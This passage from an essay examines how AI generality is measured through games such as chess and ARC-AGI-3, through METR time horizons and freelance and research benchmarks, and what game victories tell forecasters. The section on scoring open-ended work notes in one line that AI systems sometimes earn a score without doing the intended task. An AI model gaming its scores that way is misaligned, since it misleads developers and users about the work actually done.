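- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. One that needs 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth.

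A program that can only play chess scores almost nothing, however well it plays. If chess against a certain opponent took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most 2^−1000 to the score. An agent must do fairly well in a great many environments to score highly. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what happens.

No one can calculate this total. It has infinitely many terms, and no general procedure can find K, because a short program for an environment doesn't rule out a shorter one. The weights also depend on the programming language. If a game takes ten more bits to describe in one language than in another, it counts about a thousandth as much in the first.

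In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version that people could run. Testers would draw games at random from a language for describing games and give the agent a limited time with each. The language would favour games like those people play, since most short programs make very dull ones. Favouring such games solves a practical problem, but it brings human taste back into a measure that was meant to exclude it.

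### Skill that practice can buy

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't depend on where an agent's ability came from. An agent whose builders had stored the right strategies for thousands of simple environments would do as well as one that learned them during the test. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that enough built-in knowledge or training data can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so its skill shows little about its intelligence.

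Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. In outline, a task on which the system reaches a given standard contributes

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The top of the fraction is large when the test situations differ a lot from those the system practised on. The bottom grows with what the system already knew and what it saw while learning. AlphaZero scores low on chess because it took 44 million games to learn. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either.

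By this definition, a child who plays poor but legal chess after one afternoon may be more intelligent than AlphaZero. For a fixed task, performance matters more than how quickly the system learned. A patient wants the more accurate diagnosis, however much training the system needed. But general AI would have to handle tasks that nobody prepared it for, so its speed of learning would matter a great deal.

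### Programs that receive the rules at the start

An older approach, general game playing, gives a program the rules only just before the match. Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford University started an annual competition in 2005. The organisers wrote each game's rules in a logical language, and a program had a short time to study them before its first move. The program's builders couldn't add a library of openings or an evaluation function for a game they had never seen.

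Programs got good at unfamiliar games without learning much. Given a game's exact rules, a program can simulate thousands of random games to the end and pick the move that does best. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the 2007 general game playing competition with Monte Carlo tree search, which was also improving computer Go at the time. The language originally used to write the rules could describe only games without chance or hidden information. A program built for one game would also usually beat a general program at it.

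A later competition used simple video games. In its main contest, programs got a simulator instead of written rules and had 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Unlike a match against Kasparov, both competitions rewarded the ability to play many different games, but the organisers still supplied the rules or simulator that programs needed to search possible moves.

### Two minutes each with a hundred games

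Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, propose testing machines on "all conceivable human games", meaning any game that people might design for other people. They reject Legg and Hutter's weights because nobody would build or enjoy most of the games a computer could run. They argue that people invent games as small versions of real activities, so the whole collection should call on nearly every human skill.

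The researchers began with 7,500 places on Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from Steam, a store for computer games. They kept popular, well-reviewed games and had a language model judge whether each could be played in a few minutes, rewritten in JavaScript, scored numerically and learned without much special knowledge. Another model rewrote the hundred games that remained. People then played the new versions and asked for corrections until the games worked, which took about half an hour a game.

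Each of 106 people played ten of the games, with two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played all 100 games three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the test software paused the game after each second of play. The model then received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose its actions for the next second.

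The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people, so two minutes of play often took them 20 minutes or more.

The figure of 8.5% is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. The models scored close to 8.5% on hardly any of the games. They scored under 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games, 10–30% on most of the others, and above the median on a few easy ones. A model that scored 20% on two-thirds of the games and 1% on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 7% and an ordinary average of about 14%, both far below human play.

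The models did worst at games that needed memory, planning or working out how the game behaved. They approached human performance only in games that relied heavily on one ability, and their scores fell steeply in games that needed several together.

These models are several generations old, so the size of the gap is probably a poor guide to the models of December 2026. The choice of games is a more lasting limitation. Ying and colleagues included only games with a quantifiable score, and required every rewritten game to show a score that rises with progress. A model could therefore match people on all hundred games without deciding for itself what counted as doing well. If everyday life is full of situations without a score, the collection doesn't test one of the skills that games were supposed to represent.

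### Games without instructions

In the best-known test of this kind, players aren't even told the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, guess the goal and then achieve it. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

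There are 135 games, and the foundation keeps 110 of them private. Each has several levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game works. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person would fail some of them. People who solved a game took a median of about eight minutes.

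The score for a level compares numbers of actions:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number the middle performer took among the people who completed the level. If h is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25%. One that took 100 would get 1%, but the testers stop a model at five times h, when it could earn only 4%. A model that takes fewer than h actions can get up to 115% for the level, though the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so completing only the first three at the human pace gives 40%.

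At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% as the best score under the first rules, which compared models with the second-best of the ten people. The April version of the rules uses the middle performer and gives a best score of 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's own settings |
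|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.5% | None given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | None given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | None given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | None given |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on results the foundation released on December 4. When GPT-5.6 Sol was new, Alberto extrapolated the trend from GPT-5.5's 0.43% in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and predicted that the test would be saturated by the end of the year. This prediction was correct for results obtained with the providers' own settings.

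The later models were also efficient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the 96% may no longer be exact.

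Chollet's definition is about efficiency in general, but this test measures only efficiency in actions. Astra's best standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the people who tested the games received at most about $21 a game. The scoring rules also put no limit or penalty on how much a model thinks between moves.

Even so, these results weaken the sceptic's claim that machines surpass people only where somebody supplies fixed rules, a place to practise and a score. In ARC-AGI-3 the rules are fixed, but the machine has to discover both the rules and the goal, and it can't practise the private games beforehand. Each game still has a goal chosen by its designer, and it signals when a level is over. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports the foundation's own view that this is a limited test in closed environments, and that saturating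 it does not prove general AI.

### Who gets the credit, the model or the harness?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% with two different harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve old mathematical problems and beat the video game Pokémon FireRed but did badly at small puzzles. With its reasoning preserved and condensed, the model's score on the public games rose from about 13% to 38%.

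It seems reasonable to count such a setting as part of the model. A person playing a new game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and would also do badly if they forgot it after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet takes much the same view. He accepts general settings that are open to all customers and weren't developed for the test, as long as testers report them with the cost. He rules out a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

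Many cases fall between the two. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. The harness reached 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5 retrying the games that went badly. Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5% without such help, but that was on the private games. The harness doesn't give the model answers, but it does supply a method of investigation, and the test is partly meant to measure whether a model can find such a method itself. Two months later, Astra was building compact models of the games without being told to, so the harness's designers had arguably just supplied a method that a model would soon find on its own.

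A harness can also help with some games and do nothing for others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The harness's builders had worked with three of the public games, so a score obtained with it may measure how closely the test resembles those games.

Harnesses matter even more in long games. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, in which a player explores towns and caves and trains creatures to fight. According to Google's technical report, the first complete run took 813 hours and the second took about 406, after the developer had improved the harness. A person needs perhaps 30 hours. The harness turned parts of the screen into text and let Gemini use separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder-pushing puzzles.

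Pokémon tests whether a system can pursue a goal through thousands of steps, but the game is familiar because the internet is full of guides to it. These guides can mislead as well as help. The same report describes Gemini spending many hours looking for Tea, an item that players need in the later remakes but that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue.

### How new is a new game?

Keeping the games private stops a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. The foundation gave Gemini 3 a puzzle as numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the test uses for those numbers.

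Something similar may explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on puzzles of the same kind, though the Witness results can't show whether Anthropic trained the model that way.

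Such practice is fair, and a person who has played many puzzle games will also do better at the next one. But it matters under Chollet's definition, which measures the skill gained relative to experience. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts the actions a model takes during the test but not those it took in training. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in the efficiency Chollet wants to measure, and only their makers would know about the difference.

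A system designed for these games can score as well as a more general one. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a small research group, won the public competition on the same test with such a system, scoring 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. Astra also does mathematics and writes software, so the same score from Astra is much better evidence of generality.

### Togelius's test and the objections to it

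Julian Togelius argued in 2026 that AI still cannot learn a newly bought video game, as a keen player does every week. Game-playing programs need separate training for each game, and language models have done badly at games unlike those described in their training data. Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which one system would have to learn the top 100 games from a store such as Steam or the App Store, without special preparation and in about the time a person takes.

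This test would be much harder than the one by Ying and colleagues, which used similar games cut down to two minutes, with keyboard controls and regular pauses. A popular game can last 50 hours and involve a story, a three-dimensional world and other people. This test would also be harder than ARC-AGI-3 in most ways, though commercial games usually explain what the player is supposed to do.

One objection is that games made by people suit people. A player who sees a ladder, a key and a door already knows roughly what to do. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They disguised the objects in a simple game without changing its underlying structure, and the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20.

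This large effect means that a person's quick success at a new game comes partly from old knowledge. People also bring years of practice with similar games. But models bring knowledge too, from more reviews, guides and game code than anyone could read. There is no common scale for the two kinds of experience, so neither side can show that the comparison is fair. ARC-AGI-3 handles this better than a test on popular games would, because it leaves out ladders and keys. Its human testers still knew what a level was, and that pressing an arrow key usually moves something.

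Another objection is that models receive the game in an awkward form. They were too slow to play Ying and colleagues' games unless the games paused constantly. But the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games, where quick reactions hardly matter, so speed doesn't explain most of that gap.

Reading the screen may be a more serious handicap. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that it is not, because the right harness lets a model succeed with the same input. That doesn't quite follow, because the Duke harness let the model run code on its records of the game, and the code could have helped it read the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is perception rather than planning. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, and on a typical cleared level it used 77% as many actions as the human baseline. It planned well once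 it had understood the grid. On this view, the low scores of early 2026 partly reflected how hard it is to find shapes in a list of 4,096 numbers, and the gap in reasoning was smaller than it looked.

Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues question whether AI should be measured against human intelligence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people are specialists too, because evolution made us good at what our survival required. We seem general to ourselves because we rarely notice the tasks we can't do at all. They would judge an AI by how quickly it learns to outdo people at tasks that matter, including some that people can't do.

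If they are right, a test on a hundred popular games measures how humanlike a system is, and it could miss great ability of another kind. This is a good argument against calling such a test a measure of intelligence in general, but a weaker one against using it to look for general AI, since the usual definition already takes people as the standard. The paper also agrees with Chollet that speed of adaptation is more informative than a high level of skill at one task, which is the point that matters most for chess.

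### Rules that change without warning

In all these tests the rules stay the same once the player has discovered them, or at most become more complicated from one level to the next. Some researchers want games that change less predictably. In 2019 the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme on unexpected novelty, and its manager, Ted Senator, asked what a chess program would do if rooks began to move like bishops in the middle of a game. In 2025 Lance Ying and others called for games whose underlying structure keeps changing, so that neither a model nor its makers could prepare for them.

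If the rule for how rooks move changed, Stockfish would keep suggesting the old moves until somebody rewrote its code. AlphaZero would choose legal moves if someone updated its simulator, but its network would still evaluate positions based on what had worked under the old rules. A person would probably test what the rook could now do and plan from there. A general-purpose model could do the same if it treated a failed move as a sign that the rules had changed rather than as a typing error.

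A test could count how many moves a player takes to recover after the rules change, and compare people with machines as ARC-AGI-3 does. It would be harder to prepare for, because practice with the old rules would be partly a disadvantage. But the designers would have to vary the kind of change. If every test game altered how one piece moves, developers would soon train their models to expect that.

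## Do clean scores predict open-ended work?

Every game so far, familiar or not, ends with a result that a computer can work out, and chess is the clearest example. Much of the work people do has no such result, so progress toward general AI depends on whether systems that improve at tasks like chess also improve at work that nobody can score as clearly.

### A chess game and a chess tournament

A chess tournament produces a clean score for its players but not for its organisers. An automatic score could fail in three ways as a proxy for how well somebody ran the tournament.

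A clean score for open-ended work might cover only the parts of the job that are easy to score. A chess result leaves nothing out, because any checkmate wins the game, however ugly. If the job were organising a chess tournament, software could check that the pairings follow the rules, the rounds start on time and the accounts balance. It would have trouble checking whether the arbiter dealt fairly with an accusation of cheating or whether the players went home wanting to come back, so an organiser could pass every check and still run a miserable event.

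Developers also tune systems to the scores they use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, discussed below, used only tasks with automatic scores, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, works best on such tasks. Scores on these tasks may therefore rise faster than ability on others. This does little harm in chess, because winning games is what the developers want. But if a club judges its tournament organiser by the number of entries, the organiser can set a record by cutting the fee and squeezing 200 players into a room for 120. AI systems also sometimes earn a score without doing the task its designers intended.

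Deciding what counts as success is often the hard part of real work. A chess club planning a tournament might want its best juniors to earn title norms, which means paying grandmasters to play. Or it might want a cheap weekend for beginners, or a profit. These aims conflict, and parents, sponsors and players may still disagree about them after the event. If somebody tells an AI system to sign up three grandmasters for under €5,000, they have already made most of that decision.

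A better test can solve one of these problems and leave the others unsolved. For example, human judges can notice the miserable atmosphere that software misses but still judge the event against aims that somebody else chose.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, produced the best-known scale for measuring the work of general-purpose models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

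A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits this curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a 15-minute task and 20% for a four-hour task. This is the same curve as in the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent and the logarithm of time in place of the rating.

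The horizon for 50% success was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. It doubled about every seven months. The newsletter Understanding AI gives three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. For 80% success, Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter.

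However, multiplying the length of a task by ten does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

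The hours also depend on who does the job. When Kwa and colleagues took some small jobs from their own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Someone who has run the same tournament for ten years has a similar advantage over a capable newcomer. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. One job took a maintainer less than five minutes, but models failed at it in all 30 attempts.

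### Why is there no chess engine on the chart?

Some readers of METR's time-horizon chart have asked why it doesn't include a chess engine. A serious game lasts several hours, and Deep Blue won such games in 1997. If a game counted as a task, Deep Blue would have had a time horizon of several hours 28 years before GPT-5 reached three hours.

A horizon describes performance on the whole collection of tasks. Deep Blue could not have picked out the shell script, so its horizon on METR's tasks would be close to zero. Kwa and colleagues ran each model with a general harness and no task-specific advice on the tasks that take people a minute or longer, and with a simple prompt on the 66 shorter ones. A system has to attempt the whole range without being rebuilt for each task, and only general-purpose models can do that.

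This rule seems fair for a chart meant to follow general-purpose systems, because it applies equally to all of them, however they work inside. It would also allow a language model to download Stockfish to play a game. A critic can still object that the rule is convenient, because it apparently allows extra search by a language model but not by a chess engine. The chart puts early models that simply continued text on the same line as later ones that use a great deal of computing on each task.

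But the chart leaves out narrow systems such as chess engines, which managed hours-long games without getting any better at other work. Its rising line for general-purpose models is therefore no evidence that success at one long task leads to success at others.

Chess also shows why the time a task takes is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. A game against a club player can last as long as a game against Kasparov. An engine can also treat a four-hour game as 40 separate problems, carrying little from one move to the next except the position. Organising a tournament, by contrast, takes months in which early decisions constrain later ones. For example, the hall booked in March limits how many players the organiser can accept in August.

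### Messier tasks

Because every METR task had an automatic score, Kwa and colleagues checked whether models did worse when a task was more like ordinary work. They gave each of the longer tasks one point for every "messiness" factor it had, out of a possible 16. The average was 3.2 points, and no task had more than eight. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

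They did not rate chess or tournaments, but their definitions give roughly these answers for nine of the factors:

| Factor | Playing a chess game | Running a chess tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents exploit weak decisions | Yes | Rarely |
| An early mistake can do permanent damage | Yes | Yes |
| There is no returning to the start | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody provides a way to check progress | Yes | Yes |
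| The situation changes even if you do nothing | Only the clock | Yes |
| Several things need coordinating at once | No | Yes |
| A person has to judge the result | No | Yes |
| The relative importance of the aims is unclear | No | Yes |
| Meeting the stated conditions can miss the point | No | Yes |

By this count, a chess game gets at least four points, more than METR's average task. So a task with a clean score can still be messy in other ways. Chess engines cope with all of those four difficulties. The total combines difficulties that machines overcame long ago with others that no board game has.

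Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8%. But models improved just as fast on the messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner groups.

This is some of the best early evidence that performance on clean and messy tasks improves together, but even the messier tasks had automatic scores, and none was nearly as messy as the research paper. Kwa and colleagues also chose factors that they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so the measured penalty for messiness may be too high for other models.

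One small experiment suggests that making a task messier can even help an AI model. The researchers took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had called the right document the "AR report", while the document itself used the name "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact words, found nothing and guessed. When the question was vaguer, it searched more widely.

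### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

Software allows a more direct comparison because the same piece of work can get both an automatic score and a human judgement. A project's tests check whether a code change works, and its maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports how an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke the project's formatting rules.

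The agent had still done useful work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. The sample was also tiny, the agent was basic, and both projects have unusually strict standards. Even so, the result helped explain why AI tools had slowed experienced developers down in METR's randomised trial on such projects, even though METR had measured a time horizon of about an hour for this model.

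METR (2026) later studied SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems from real projects. It found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that passed the benchmark's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR did not present this as a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to respond to a maintainer's comments, as a human developer would.

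Newer tests try to measure the maintainer's decision itself. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built one called FrontierCode by asking more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks based on projects they maintain. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the developers spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change has to pass hidden tests and meet criteria written by a maintainer, such as following the project's conventions and not breaking anything that used to work.

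In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only about 13% on the hardest tasks in an earlier version of the FrontierCode test, according to the newsletter Latent Space, when scores above 50% were common on tests like SWE-bench. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and in November Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the company's comparison. The two figures come from different versions of the test, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

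FrontierCode covers much more of a programmer's job than ordinary tests do. It does this by turning maintainers' judgement into criteria that a grader can apply repeatedly, but developers can tune models to those criteria too. If the criteria describe good code well, the tuning will produce better code. Otherwise, models will eventually pass FrontierCode with changes that maintainers don't want.

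### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers more than software. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often people judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's November 2026 announcement gives scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

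Scores on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, even though automated tests can't measure whether a client would accept a piece of freelance work. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress stops where automatic scoring ends. In October 2025, a sceptic could still reasonably have cited the index as proof that high benchmark scores meant little for paid work.

The index still leaves out part of what a good tournament organiser does. A freelancer needs judgement to interpret a brief, but the client has already decided that the project is worth doing and written the brief. An organiser often has to do both before hiring someone to design the poster.

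### Research with and without a fixed problem

AI research provides evidence about this last step, because testers can give a model either a problem with a score or one where it must decide what counts as an answer.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) took the first approach. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests only the last two. The model receives one of eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model. It describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. The model can use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

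The model's multiplier is the time a human expert takes to reach a given score divided by the time the model takes to reach it. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

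The best models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring the time they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So even with clean scores, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the choice of score. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that their results may overstate progress in research generally, because they deliberately designed the problems to be easy to check and to give quick feedback.

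In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that has no clean score. They gave the agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it can handle. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

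They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents struggled mostly with judgement. Their early ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their model budget. An AI reviewer they consulted rejected draft after draft. The agents needed to rethink the design, but they mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

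The comparison with TasteVal is imperfect because Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

The lack of a score may be only part of the reason that agents fail at research. Suppose testers asked a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had not seen. The goal would be clear, and they could measure any improvement, but the model might still fail to invent one.

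Testers also struggle to measure the part of taste that TasteVal leaves out. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers judging which proposal in each pair was better. Other human researchers agree with those choices an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be about as much agreement as research proposals allow, whereas the rules of chess determine the result of every game.

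### Did messy work catch up?

One reading of these results is that clean, automatic scores, taken at face value, make AI look more useful than it is. In 2025 an agent passed more than a third of its tests without producing anything a maintainer could merge. In 2026 a model beat experts at experiments on fixed problems, while agents given whole research questions wrote papers that the experts rejected.

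On the other reading, clean scores were an early sign of abilities that reached ordinary work about a year later. Agents improved as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its cleaner ones, and they went from failing at nearly all the freelance projects to matching professionals on two-fifths of them.

Both readings fit the evidence for work that comes with a brief, since high scores exaggerated what models could do at the time, but the models later did much of that work. There is much less evidence that high scores have been followed by progress on work in which the system must also choose the aim. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from mid-2026 and plan to try newer ones, so their result may soon be out of date, as the first Remote Labor Index result was.

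Chess engines have not caught up in this way. They have improved enormously since 1997 but are no closer to being able to organize a tournament. General-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks together, so a better score on one gives some reason to expect better work on others. A clean score is therefore a more useful sign in a system that can at least attempt open-ended work.

The missing judgement also matters more in some jobs than in others. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development at the leading companies needs open-ended research, and how much consists of improving scores on measures that have already been chosen. If it is mostly the latter, a system could greatly speed up AI development and still be bad at open-ended work such as organising a chess tournament.

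## What can a game victory tell a forecaster?

When a machine beats a champion, forecasters may change their estimate of when general AI will arrive, and probability theory gives a rule for how much. The victory is evidence that general AI is near only to the extent that it was more likely if general AI is near than if it is far off.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that general AI is near, meaning within 20 years, say. A program then wins at some game. The new forecast is

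0.1 × a / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × b)

where a is the chance of such a win if general AI is near, and b is the chance if it is far off. If a is 90% and b is 80%, the forecast becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. If a is 90% and b is 10%, it becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The same rule gives the forecast if no machine wins in the time allowed.

| Chance of a win if general AI is near (a) | Chance if it is far off (b) | Forecast after a win | Forecast after no win |
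|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

In the first row, a failure would have been bigger news than the win, because the forecaster expected a win either way.

People who disagree about what a chess victory shows usually disagree about b, the chance that somebody builds a champion by some narrower route. Hofstadter guessed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone, which amounted to putting b close to zero. People seldom disagree about a, because a world on the verge of general AI would very probably have machines that play chess well.

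A forecaster can revise b after learning how a program won. A determined company could plainly produce Deep Blue's special chips and thousands of hand-made features while general AI was still a long way off. Later wins by the same method add less than the first. Three separate wins like the one in the first row would raise the forecast from 10% to about 14%, but AlphaZero's wins at chess, shogi and Go were not separate, because one procedure produced them all.

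### Predictions and bets about chess

In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Computers would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon admitted that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind. One proved theorems, one played a fair game of checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length.

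The chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. The speech distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones and said that most important decisions by executives were ill-structured. Simon and Newell thought they had the beginnings of a theory of how people solve ill-structured problems, so they expected it to bring success in chess, mathematics and music at about the same time. But Deep Blue could not prove theorems, and machines did not prove many important ones until 29 years after its victory.

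In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The predictions about chess and mathematics have held up well as a list of what computers would eventually do, but they were useless as forecasts of when.

John McCarthy put money on a similar forecast. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, he lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that it would not. The party's host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Two more researchers joined later, and the total more than doubled.

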